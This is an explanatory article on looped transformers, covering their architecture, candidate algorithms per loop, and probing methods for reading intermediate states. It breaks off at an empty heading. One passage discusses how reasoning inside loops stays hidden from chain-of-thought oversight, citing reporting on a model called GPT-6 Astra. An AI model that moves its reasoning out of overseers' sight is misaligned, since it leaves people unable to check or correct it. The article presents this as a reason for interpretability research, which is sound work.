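# Probing what each loop of a trained looped model computes

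## Looped models and the question of what each loop does

A looped model is a neural network that passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it gives an answer. Most language models instead use each layer once, and each layer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Papers also call looped models recurrent-depth or weight-tied models, and they also call a loop, which is one pass through the block, an iteration or a recurrence. The idea dates from the Universal Transformer of 2018. According to *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026), it then received little attention until good results from models with billions of parameters revived interest in it.

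A looped model applies the same block repeatedly, much as many algorithms repeat one operation, such as following the next link or multiplying by the next factor. A trained looped model might carry out one step of such an algorithm per loop, so that its state after the third loop holds the algorithm's intermediate result after the third step. Researchers can test this by reading the model's state after each loop.

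### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector changes as it passes through the network, and its current value is the hidden state at that token's position. "Hidden state" also refers to the whole set of vectors, one per position.

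A layer changes the hidden state in two steps. First, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a "query" and a "key" from each vector, and where the query at one position matches the key at another, information flows from the second position to the first. Then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. What one layer adds stays available to later layers until something cancels it, so an intermediate result can persist long enough for researchers to detect it.

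After the last layer, the output head converts the vector at a position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a language model, these probabilities are the prediction of the next token.

### The loop

Write h(t) for the hidden state after t loops and F for the shared block. The model then computes

h(t+1) = F(h(t), input)

with the same weights in F every time. After T loops the output head reads h(T). If the block has L layers, the model performs L × T layer evaluations, and that product is its effective depth. Sesodia and colleagues trained a four-layer block that loops eight times, for an effective depth of 32. It has 3.22 million parameters, while their untied model of 32 separate layers has 25.72 million. Both do about the same amount of arithmetic. Looping saves storage and leaves the computing bill where it was.

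The second argument of F, the input, is optional. Sesodia and colleagues omit it and feed the block only its own last output and a learned vector that marks the loop number. Other designs also give the block the encoded input at every loop, which is called input injection. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, explain the reason by analogy with gradient descent, which minimizes a function by repeated small steps downhill. If the function depends on some data, every step has to use that data. A process that received the data only at the start could not reliably settle on the right answer for it. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, converted a small ordinary language model into a looped one and found that, without re-injection, a few loops were enough to push the hidden states outside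 the range that the pretrained layers could handle.

Many designs also keep some ordinary layers outside the loop. The prelude, before the loop, turns tokens into a representation the block can process. The coda, after the loop, turns the final state into one the output head can use. The usual justification is that the first and last layers of ordinary language models function visibly differently from the rest, while the middle layers are to some degree interchangeable. A coda makes the intermediate states harder to read, because states inside the loop need not be in the format the output head requires.

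The loop budget is the number of loops a model gets in training. Some developers fix it, while others draw a new number at each training step so that the model has to cope with stopping early or late. The evidence favors different choices for different goals. *ARLoop* (2026) compared the two and found that models with a fixed budget of four loops predicted text better and scored higher on downstream tasks, at both 140 and 370 million parameters. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that sampled budgets helped a model keep its performance far beyond the loop counts it had met in training, though training sometimes collapsed with one of the two layer designs tested. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Ma (2026) argues that broad sampling spreads the training signal thinly over loop counts nobody intends to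 use, and has the model learn the distribution of loop counts instead.

### Huginn and Ouro

Two pretrained language models come up again and again in this research, and they differ in nearly every respect just described.

Geiping and colleagues built Huginn-3.5B, a 3.5-billion-parameter model trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two prelude layers, four looped layers and two coda layers. The state starts as random noise, and the looped layers receive the encoded input at every loop. During training, the loop count varied randomly around an average of about 32, usually somewhat below it and occasionally far above. To save memory, they backpropagated through only the last eight loops. With 32 loops, Huginn has an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, though it stores only eight. Looping clearly improves its accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Huginn solves almost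 none with one loop and 35 to 42 percent with 32, depending on how strictly answers are matched. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick a plausible continuation of a passage, it comes near its best score with only eight loops.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* and trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens. It comes in two sizes: 24 layers with 1.4 billion parameters, and 48 layers with 2.6 billion. The whole stack runs four times, with no prelude or coda, for an effective depth of 96 or 192 layers. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops but cut the number to four after the training loss spiked.

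After each of Ouro's four loops, its output head makes a prediction, and a small added component, the exit gate, gives a probability of stopping there. The training loss combines the four predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Ouro is convenient to study because it is trained to give an answer at every loop. But training compares all four predictions with the same next token. This doesn't reward the model for holding an intermediate result after loop 2, and it may well train the model to reach the final answer in the early loops.

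### A pointer on a cycle

A ring of five nodes can illustrate how one fixed block could carry out an algorithm. The prompt lists the ring's links in shuffled order (E→C, A→D, B→E, C→A, D→B) and asks which node lies three hops from D.

Suppose that the hidden state at the end of the question holds the current node and the number of hops left, and that the position of each link in the prompt holds both ends of that link. The block can then use attention to find the link that begins with the current node and copy the node at the other end. The feed-forward part replaces the old node with the new one and lowers the count by one. The output has the same format as the input, so the same weights can work on it again.

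| Loop | Node going in | Matching link | Node coming out | Hops left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | D→B | B | 2 |
| 2 | B | B→E | E | 1 |
| 3 | E | E→C | C | 0 |
| 4 | C | none needed | C | 0 |

In the fourth loop, the count has reached zero and the block changes nothing. A fixed point is a state that a further loop leaves unchanged.

An untied network can do the same walk, but it has to learn and store a separate copy of the lookup in every layer that uses it. This is the main reason to expect looped models to favour step-by-step procedures, but it doesn't show that they do. A block of four layers has room for more than one lookup, so the same model might make two hops per loop or reach the answer some other way.

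Sesodia and colleagues use a larger version of this puzzle, with 16 nodes. In their example, the walk goes from node 3 through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. In Shapiro's version, people pass something along, from Ben to Max to Eve to Kai. Shapiro first trained the model to produce the pattern in the table by checking the state after each loop against the right name (Max after the first, Eve after the second). Shapiro later graded only the final answer during training, and the model still took one step per loop. A pretrained language model can evidently carry out such a procedure, though Shapiro had taught this one the steps.

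### What the proofs establish

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) showed that looped transformers can, in principle, execute programs. They wrote the weights by hand, using at most 13 layers. The input sequence holds the program and its memory, and each loop carries out one instruction, so a longer program needs more loops but no more layers. Their version of a one-instruction computer has nine layers. Its instruction subtracts one number from another, then jumps to another line of the program if the result is zero or less.

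*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any transformer that writes m tokens of chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, there is a slightly larger looped transformer that gives the same output after m loops without writing any intermediate text. The construction places m blank positions after the input and uses a counter to track the loop. Each loop fills in one blank. Attention brings over the result from the previous position, and the feed-forward layers imitate the choice of a token.

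The same paper also contains constructions that need far fewer loops than one per step, so the theory allows several ways to divide a task among loops. For example, the p-hop task requires p successive jumps back through a string of letters, and Saunshi and colleagues show that a single looped layer can solve it in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 loops, or seven loops for 32 jumps. More generally, Xu and Sato (2025) argue in *To CoT or To Loop?* that the number of written steps grows with the total size of a computation, while the number of loops need only grow with its depth, the longest chain of operations that have to wait for one another.

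More importantly, all of these results concern weights that a person chose. Giannou and colleagues warn that their method "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained". Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that some trained solutions worked on inputs unlike those in training, while others fit the training range equally well but failed outside it, which the paper calls a selection problem. High accuracy doesn't show which solution a model learned, either. Saunshi and colleagues trained a single layer, looped 12 times, to add 32 three-digit numbers, and it was right 99.6 percent of the time. An untied 12-layer model scored 100 percent, but the two may use different methods.

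### The question and what hangs on it

When a looped model is trained only on final answers, do its states after successive loops hold the intermediate results of the intended algorithm? Sesodia and colleagues suggest that the loop may run an algorithm, advancing by a fixed number of steps each time, or may only simulate a deeper untied stack with fewer parameters. The restriction to final answers matters because of cases like Shapiro's. If the training loss doesn't depend on the intermediate nodes and they still appear in order, the model learned the procedure without supervision on its steps.

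Finding out what each loop does requires tasks in which every intermediate result has a known correct value, which ordinary text rarely provides. Researchers therefore use puzzles, and they read the model's states with tools such as small classifiers trained to recover the current node from a vector.

One practical reason to study what each loop computes is that adding loops after training might let a model solve harder problems. If a block performs one step per loop, more loops should let it solve problems that need more steps. This sometimes works. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found that extra loops let small models chain together more facts than they had in training, up to a point where further loops spoiled the predictions. Ouro's scores fall with extra loops. On the MMLU knowledge test, the 1.4-billion-parameter base model falls from 67.45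 percent at four loops to 64.49 at eight. The version of the larger model trained for reasoning drops from 64.7 to 39 percent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Liu (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, describes later loops overwriting correct deductions and even undoing finished solutions. A modified design that controls how much of each update to accept kept improving on hard Sudoku puzzles beyond 20,000 effective steps. Knowing what each loop computes would help explain why extra loops help some models and harm others.

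A related problem is that some stopping rules can end the computation too early. Huginn can stop when two successive loops give almost the same output probabilities. For Ouro, Zhu and colleagues compared the exit gate with a simpler rule that stops once the hidden state barely changes, and the simpler rule came within one or two points of the gate on MMLU at moderate budgets. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) treats the sequence of states and the choice of where to stop separately, which seems right because a state can stop changing before the computation is finished. In the pointer example, the state stops changing only once the model has reached the answer. But a model that held node B for two loops before moving on would trigger the rule halfway round the ring and output B as its answer.

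The last reason is oversight, because people who supervise reasoning models rely partly on reading the chain of thought, which never shows what happens inside the loops. This worry reached a wide audience in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Information reported two days before the release that Astra used recurrent depth and that the design could make some or all of its reasoning invisible, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computations of current frontier models, including Astra, were within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, doubted that looping caused shorter written reasoning, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and needs to write out less of its working.

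Pachocki's figure, if it is correct, is an upper limit on how many dependent steps a model can take between one written token and the next, but it does not show what those steps are. If the state after each loop held a legible intermediate result, an overseer could read those states where there is no text.

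## Stating what each candidate algorithm predicts

Several algorithms can traverse the same ring of nodes but visit different nodes, so whether a hidden state holds an intermediate result depends on which algorithm's results one looks for. A researcher who probes first and picks the algorithm afterwards can choose from many loops, layers and positions, and will probably find some probe result that fits the algorithm they pick. Before probing, the researcher should therefore list, for each candidate algorithm, which values should be readable, at which position, and after which loop.

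*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies networks so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple true-or-false functions. Even there, several different algorithms passed causal tests as accounts of the same network. Written predictions don't solve this problem, but they show which candidates predict the same readings, and one can then look for a task on which their predictions differ. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes testable predictions part of the definition of a valid explanation. Many current explanations fall short of the standards in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), partly because several features of a network can appear to influence one behaviour and nobody has a principled way to tell which is the cause.

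### Choosing a task

The ring puzzle supplies the known intermediate values that such a comparison needs: a few lines of code give the node after each hop.

The intermediate values also have to differ from the final answer. Otherwise a probe that detects the answer early will look like one that detects an intermediate step. Sesodia and colleagues therefore use only links that form a single ring of 16 nodes, so the first 15 hops reach 15 different nodes. Unrestricted links could form several small rings, and on a ring of four the walk returns to its start after four hops and again after eight. Running parity (whether the count of 1s so far is odd or even) is a poor fit for this requirement, because an intermediate value equals the final one about half the time.

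It should also be impossible to guess the value from the input without computing it. Sesodia and colleagues draw a new ring for each prompt and shuffle its links, so the model can't identify a node from memory or from the order in which the links are printed, and a blind guess is right one time in 16. The start node fails this condition because it appears in the question. The first hop is also weak evidence, since finding it takes only one lookup.

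It also matters whether the model is trained to output the intermediate values, which it is not in Sesodia and colleagues' ring puzzle. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses running products and grades the product at every position, so a model can't succeed by getting only the last one right. Because the intermediate products are training targets, finding them at the end is expected. Training does not fix when each one appears, and that timing distinguishes the algorithms.

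### An eight-hop walk on a 16-node ring

The start node is hop 0 and the answer is hop 8. The table lists which node should become readable for the first time after each loop at the query position, where the model is about to write its answer. It lists only first appearances because old values can remain in the residual stream.

| Loop | One hop per loop | Two hops per loop | Pointer doubling | Direct shortcut |
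|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hop 1 | hop 2 | hop 2 | nothing |
| 2 | hop 2 | hop 4 | hop 4 | hop 8 (answer) |
| 3 | hop 3 | hop 6 | hop 8 (answer) | no change |
| 4 | hop 4 | hop 8 (answer) | no change | no change |
| 5 | hop 5 | no change | no change | no change |
| 6 | hop 6 | no change | no change | no change |
| 7 | hop 7 | no change | no change | no change |
| 8 | hop 8 (answer) | no change | no change | no change |

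The choice of loop 2 for the shortcut is arbitrary. If the model uses a shortcut, the answer should appear without the earlier nodes in the walk, and a longer walk should take no more loops than a shorter one.

In pointer doubling, every node starts with a pointer to the next node. In each loop, every node replaces its pointer with the pointer held by the node it points to, which doubles the length of every pointer. In the earlier five-node ring (D→B→E→C→A→D), D's pointer moves from B to E and then to A. Three doublings cover eight hops, and hops 3, 5, 6 and 7 never appear at the query position.

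Two hops per loop and pointer doubling predict the same results for the first two loops, so four-hop walks can't distinguish them, but an eight-hop walk does at loop 3. Doubling can also look like a shortcut. If the query position receives the answer only once the pointers are long enough, hops 1 to 7 never appear there. Probing the link positions as well can reveal the doubling, because they come to hold nodes two, four and eight hops further on, whereas a plain walk doesn't need to change them.

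Training can find pointer doubling, at least on the p-hop task, in which the model jumps back through a string of letters. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives a hand-built solution that uses two layers to prepare one-hop pointers and then doubles their length once per layer. Each position also keeps a partial answer for hop counts that aren't powers of two, so that six hops, for example, combine a jump of two with a jump of four. In trained untied models, each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops the model could handle, from up to four hops with four layers to up to 16 with six. In a six-layer model run on one input, attention heads in layers 2 to 6 made jumps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, which is close to doubling but not exact.

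The shuffled ring is less favourable to this method because most language models let a position attend only to earlier positions, and the link that a pointer needs may come later in the prompt. The string puzzle doesn't have this problem, since every hop leads backwards. On the ring, the model could still gather all the links at the question and double the pointers there, but a single position would then have to hold a lot of information. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for graphs. A looped model with a single layer can decide whether one node is reachable from another in roughly log₂ D loops, where D is the length of the longest shortest path between connected nodes. Their proof assumes that every position can attend to every other, which is not true of Ouro.

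A direct shortcut looks unlikely for long walks. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* shows, assuming a standard conjecture, that narrow transformers need depth that grows logarithmically with the number of hops. But eight hops is a short walk, and a wide enough model may not need that depth.

A model could also go backward around the ring, since twelve hops forward reach the same node as four hops backward. The forward route passes hops 1 to 11 and the backward route passes hops 15, 14 and 13. They share only the start and the answer, so a 12-hop query shows which way a model goes. Sesodia and colleagues checked this on one model, which went forward. With eight hops, both routes are equally long. A model that went backward would show none of hops 1 to 7, and a researcher who didn't probe for hops 9 to 15 would wrongly report a shortcut.

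### Running products over 32 positions

In a running product, each token stands for an operation, such as a rearrangement of five cups, and at every position the model has to give the combined effect of all the operations so far. The operations have to stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so one can combine the first pair and the second pair separately and then combine the two results.

A serial pass applies the next operation to the finished product at one position to get the product at the next. A parallel scan uses the grouping to double the number of operations each position covers with every loop. After one loop, each position holds the product of its own operation and the one before it. It holds the product of the last four operations after two loops and the last 32 after five. A constant-depth shortcut finishes every position after the same number of loops, c, however long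 the sequence is. The table gives the loop after which each algorithm should have finished each position.

| Position | Serial, one position per loop | Serial, four positions per loop | Parallel scan | Constant-depth shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | c |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | c |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 3 | c |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 4 | c |
| 32 | 32 | 8 | 5 | c |

The candidates include a faster serial pass because the total number of loops may not distinguish it from a scan. Zhang and colleagues trained some models with about eight loops for 32 positions, which is enough for either a scan or a serial pass that covers four positions per loop. Both algorithms finish position 16 after the same loop, but to get from there to position 32, the scan needs one more loop and the serial pass needs four.

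Zhang and colleagues measure this with the convergence time, the first loop after which the decoded answer at a position no longer changes. They look at how the slowest position's convergence time grows with input length. Linear growth points to a serial pass, logarithmic growth to a scan, and no growth to a shortcut. Their trained models mostly showed linear growth. To check the measure, they built a model that had to work serially because each token became visible only at its own loop. Its convergence time rose by exactly one loop per token. For shortcuts, they used parity models with a fixed loop budget. The convergence time of these models still rose by about 0.4 loops per token over the few lengths they solved, so the measure's reference point is firm for serial work but weaker for shortcuts.

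The choice of operations determines which columns apply. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that constant-depth shortcuts exist whenever the operations break down into simple counters and memory units, which is true of rearrangements of three or four objects but not five. Zhang and colleagues point out that ruling out a shortcut for five objects depends on an unproven conjecture, and even then the result is only that depth must grow with length. This puts little constraint on the depth needed for 32 positions. Looped models can use the scan in every case, since Saunshi and colleagues prove that these models can compute products of these operations at close to the smallest possible depth. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) leaves open when training favours a shortcut over the serial or parallel method.

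### Rival algorithms do leave different traces

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) applied this approach to ordinary transformers. They fine-tuned language models, mostly the 160-million-parameter Pythia, to give the running product of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. For each candidate algorithm, they predicted the results of two kinds of test.

One test is to train a linear probe on the state after each layer to read the running product. In a serial pass, the share of positions where the probe succeeds should rise by a fixed amount per layer. In a scan, the share should double with each layer. In a constant-depth shortcut, the share should jump to 100 percent after a few layers.

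The other test is activation patching. Li and colleagues change the first rearrangement, which changes the final answer. They then run the model on the altered sequence, restore the original hidden states at the first k positions after a chosen layer, and check whether the original answer returns. It should return only if the restored positions include the one that now carries the information about the first rearrangement. In a serial pass, that position moves one step to the right per layer, while in a scan its distance from the start doubles with each layer. In a shortcut, restoring the first position is enough in the early layers, but once the shortcut has finished, restoring positions before the last has no effect.

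Li and colleagues also consider a hybrid. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and a model can find the parity of the product by counting the odd ones in any order. The hybrid does this in a few early layers and then works out the rest with a scan. A parity probe should therefore succeed early, while the probe for the full product still improves layer by layer.

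The trained models fell into two clusters, one matching the scan and the other the hybrid. Probing and patching always agreed on which of the two a model used. Li and colleagues found no evidence of a serial pass or a pure shortcut. Three objects have six arrangements, three of each parity, so if a layer encodes only the parity, the probe should give the correct arrangement a probability of one third. It did so at about the second layer of the hybrid models, which fits the hybrid algorithm especially well. The scan models generally did better on longer sequences. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different algorithms, so a result from one trained model may not hold for the next.

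Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for the hybrid, so they may have added it to their list only after seeing the first results. That would make its fit to those results weaker evidence, but they also tested it in other ways. They found that the hybrid models have attention heads that attend mainly to odd rearrangements, while the scan models have none. They warn that a matching signature is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an algorithm, since the real mechanism may depend on things the idealized version leaves out.

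Pythia-160M has 12 layers, so at one rearrangement per layer it cannot finish a serial pass over 100 rearrangements, while a scan needs only seven layers. A looped model with 100 loops has enough depth for either algorithm, so the Pythia-160M result is not a reason to expect a scan there.

### Four standards of match

After writing down the predictions, one still has to decide how closely the probe's readings must fit them. Four standards are useful, from strict to loose. The conclusions below about method also require evidence that the model uses the values it holds, which a probe alone can't give.

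If the model computes *one step per loop*, the state after loop t holds the result of step t. If this holds at every tested problem length, the loop number shows how far the computation has got, and a problem with H steps needs H loops. These tests wouldn't show whether the pattern continues at longer lengths.

*A fixed number of steps per loop.* A model that does v steps per loop needs n/v loops, rounded up, to do n steps. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to stop a model. If v is 2, the odd-numbered steps might happen inside the block, or the model might have learned a single operation that moves two hops at once. Readings taken only at the end of each loop can't distinguish these cases, so any claim about the individual steps needs readings after each layer.

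A model might reach the intermediate results in the right order but at an uneven speed, for example by taking two loops for the first hop and later making two hops in one loop. We can then conclude that it passes through the algorithm's intermediate results, but not that every loop does the same job, and we can't calculate how many loops a longer problem will need. Longer test problems give stronger evidence about the order, because three intermediate nodes would fall into the right order by luck one time in six, while seven would do so one time in 5,040.

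Agreement on answers alone shows which function the model computes on the inputs tested, but not which method it uses, because every column in both tables passes this test.

Each standard judges a model against a particular algorithm. A model that runs pointer doubling meets the strictest standard for that algorithm, but it fails the first three standards for walking one hop at a time, because four of the nodes never appear at the query position. A report that a looped model "does not run the algorithm" therefore means little until someone has tested the model against the algorithms in the other columns.

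## Reading the state after each loop

The prediction tables list values that should become readable after particular loops. To check these predictions, a researcher must recover a node or a product from a vector of several hundred numbers and know when failing to recover it means that the vector doesn't contain it.

### Choosing the position and the layer

Sesodia and colleagues read the state at the last token before the answer, which is the space after the question mark. The model predicts the answer's first digit from that position, so the result of the walk has to reach it. They read the state after every layer, not just at the end of each loop. Their four-layer block runs for eight loops, which gives 33 states: the embedded input and the output of each of the 32 layer evaluations. Reading only the input and the loop ends would give nine states, and a hop made halfway through a loop would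 seem to happen at the end of it.

The last position isn't the right place to read the state in every model. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained two kinds of small looped model to start from an entity and follow a list of relations to other entities. One kind receives the input again at every loop and runs for as many loops as the input has tokens. It keeps the current entity at the token where it will give its answer. The researchers could read the right entity there after each loop, but rarely at the relation tokens. The other kind receives the input only once and trains with a varying number of loops. It leaves the entity reached by each relation at that relation's position. Someone who read only the answer position of this second model would probably miss most of the intermediate entities and might report that the model takes a shortcut.

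Scanning all positions on a small sample first is safer. The final measurements should then use fresh prompts, because the position that scores best in the scan will have done so partly by luck.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe computes one score for each possible value:

scores = A·h + b

Here h is the hidden state. Training the probe adjusts the matrix A and the vector b while the model's weights stay fixed. The probe's prediction is the output with the highest score. For the 16-node ring, the probe takes in 256 numbers and outputs 16 scores. Sesodia and colleagues fit a separate probe for each combination of layer and hop, which makes 33 × 8 = 264 probes for an eight-hop walk.

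The probe is linear because a more powerful one could compute part of the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an older language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's vectors, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. The linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random labels, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on parts of speech but made the probe much better at memorizing. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with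 a hidden layer.

### Splitting the data

Sesodia and colleagues generated 5,000 new prompts, each with one ring and five queries about it. They trained the probes on 4,000 prompts and tested them on the other 1,000, so no ring appeared in both sets.

An earlier version of their protocol pooled all 25,000 queries and split them at random, 80 to 20. This is weaker because a test query nearly always has a sibling in the training set that asks about the same ring, so a probe could gain by recognizing the ring. (All four siblings land on the test side only 0.2⁴ of the time, or about once in 600.) The choice of split seems to have made little difference in the one model they probed both ways. The three intermediate nodes and the answer of a four-hop walk became readable by layers 8, 12, 16 and 16 with the random split, and at layers 8, 11, 15 and 16 with the split by prompt. Taking readings only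 at loop ends would be enough to explain that gap. Some of their other results still rest on the random split, including the check that the model walks forward around the ring.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that the same mistake was one of two errors that inflated the results of an earlier paper on Ouro. Each source item had produced several rows, and a random split put rows from the same item in both the training and test sets.

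### Controls and selectivity

One control is to run the same procedure on an untrained model, because its random layers still pass the prompt along and a probe might predict a node from that alone. Sesodia and colleagues found that every probe on an untrained looped model scored within 0.008 of chance.

For the other control, they retrained the probes on shuffled labels. These probes never exceeded an accuracy of 0.19, where a blind guess scores 0.06. Selectivity at layer ℓ for hop h is then

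S(ℓ, h) = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with shuffled labels

with both accuracies measured on held-out prompts. If a probe scores 0.97 and its control 0.07, selectivity is 0.90.

This control uses shuffled labels, whereas Hewitt and Liang's control of the same name uses fixed random ones. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so even a powerful probe cannot predict them on new prompts. They expose leaks between training and test data and uneven label frequencies, but unlike fixed random labels, they don't measure how much a probe can memorize. Keeping the probe linear and testing it on unseen rings partly makes up for this.

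The shuffled control is worth running even when chance is known. Kirin's shuffled probes scored between 0.33 and 0.42 on a task where chance was 0.28, and Kirin could not find out why. One real probe scored 0.40, which was 0.12 above chance but only 0.06 above its own control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that in such a case nobody can tell whether the probe used relevant structure or something incidental.

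A probe trained on states pooled from many positions or loops needs stricter controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two. The first gives all states at one position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying where each state comes from. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. A single probe trained on all loops would need the same controls, applied by loop instead of by position, because many looped models add a marker for the loop number, which the probe could use to predict how far the walk had got.

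### Onset and retention

A hop's onset is the first layer at which its selectivity reaches 0.5. This threshold is a convention, and it can hide weaker signals. One of Sesodia and colleagues' models, a two-layer block with 16 loops, answered 96 percent of four-hop queries correctly, yet selectivity for the second and third hops peaked at 0.33 and 0.30. Neither hop has an onset by this definition, but both peaks are far above what the controls produce, so the model holds some information about the nodes at those hops. A report should therefore give the peak selectivity as well as the onset.

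Retention is the number of loops after a hop's peak for which its selectivity stays at or above half that peak. For the four-layer block with eight loops, it averaged between 1.7 and 2.6 loops on eight-hop walks, depending on the learning rate, the training runs and the probe protocol. A probe can therefore read several nodes from the same vector. After the fifth loop, for example, it may find the nodes of hops 3, 4 and 5, and only the order in which they first appeared shows which one is current.

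### The logit lens and the coda lens

The logit lens needs no trained probe. It applies the model's own output head to an intermediate state, after the same normalization that the model applies at the end:

scores = W·norm(h)

The logit lens takes the state at the end of a loop and applies W, the matrix that turns a final state into a score for every token. This is equivalent to stopping the model there and taking its answer, which *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* calls a forced exit. The lens has no parameters of its own to fit, so it cannot learn the task from the labels.

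Nodes 10 to 15 of the ring take two digits, so Sesodia and colleagues score a node by the probability that the model writes all of its digits and then the delimiter. The lens, applied after the last loop, reproduced the model's own accuracy exactly in all 24 runs they checked, while an untrained model gave no node a probability above 0.002. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, kept applying the lens up to loop 16 in models trained with six or eight loops, and found that answers in their graph walks survived the extra loops.

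In a model with a coda, a state inside the loop may not suit the output head, so the coda lens sends it through the coda first:

scores = W·norm(C(norm(h)))

where C stands for the coda. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) lists no prelude or coda for Ouro-1.4B, so there the plain lens at a loop's end is the model's ordinary output path. On Huginn the choice matters: Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, found that one and the same state gave digits through the coda lens and words such as "friendships" through the plain lens. A coda learns to process only what leaves the last layer of the block, so there is little reason to trust it on states from the middle.

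The tuned lens is another remedy for the mismatch in format. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes it as a small linear correction for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final output. That training target makes the lens better suited to finding the final answer early than to finding an intermediate node.

### What each readout can miss

The lens recovers only values already in output format. When the training loss applies only to the last loop, earlier states need not have that format. In Sesodia and colleagues' models, the lens showed the walk node by node in just one training run per loop budget, although probes could read every hop of a four-hop walk in most runs. Failing to find a value with the lens is therefore weak evidence that the value is missing.

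The loss also affects when the lens finds an answer. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* compares models of the same design, with four layers and up to six loops, on arithmetic with remainders. When the loss weighted all loops equally, the models needed 4.5 loops on average to reach 95 percent accuracy. When it gave more weight to the early loops, they needed 2.5. The loss may also explain early answers in Ouro.

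A probe has the opposite fault: it can recover values that the model no longer uses. In the training run where the lens followed the walk, the output head put at most 0.10 of its probability on nodes the walk had passed, but probes could still recover those nodes for about two more loops.

The lens can have this fault too. In the second of Liang and colleagues' models, which spreads the walk along the sequence, an entity that had been through several more loops was still decodable 96.9 percent of the time. But a score for applying the next relation correctly fell from 0.650 for a newly computed entity to 0.038 for the old one. Adding one fixed vector to the old state brought the score back to 0.698, so the state still held the entity, but in a form that the next step couldn't use. Only an intervention such as activation patching can establish whether later loops use a value.

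Both readouts can also fail when the researcher looks for more detail than the model keeps. One of Liang and colleagues' tasks multiplies a running number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the next input is 10, then 3 and 8 both lead to 31, and a model that has access to that input needs only the running number's remainder after division by 5. On this task, some models answered correctly on chains longer than any in training, though most of the earlier running numbers were only weakly readable. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models had merged numbers they no longer needed to distinguish. The natural next test would be to probe for the coarser value.

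### Convergence time

On tasks with an answer at every position, such as running products, reading the answers with the lens gives the convergence time. Let ŷᵢ(t) be the answer decoded at position i after loop t, and let T be the last loop. For an input of length n, Zhang and colleagues define it as

τ(n, i) = the smallest k such that ŷᵢ(t) = ŷᵢ(T) for every t ≥ k

Suppose the decoded answers at one position over eight loops are A, D, D, B, D, D, D, D. The convergence time is 5, even though the right answer, D, first appeared after loop 2. Zhang and colleagues include only inputs the model solves, so a stable wrong answer doesn't count as convergence.

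The largest τ over all positions is the number of loops the whole input takes. If it stays flat as n grows, that indicates the shortcut, while logarithmic growth indicates the scan and linear growth indicates the serial pass. In a serial pass, the boundary between solved and pending positions moves along the sequence. Zhang and colleagues call this boundary the computation frontier. If it advances two positions per loop, the largest τ grows with n at a slope of 0.5.

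In the calibration, the models that had to work serially had a slope of 1.00, and the parity models limited to 12 loops at every length had slopes of 0.39 to 0.41. Because of that limit, the lower slopes can't continue at greater lengths. Zhang and colleagues require at least three solved lengths before they fit a slope.

Convergence time is an upper limit on when the model finished computing a result. If a product is complete after loop 3 but reaches output format only after loop 6, τ is 6. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues limit their claims about mechanism to models in which patching confirmed the moving frontier.

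### Why the last loops look alike

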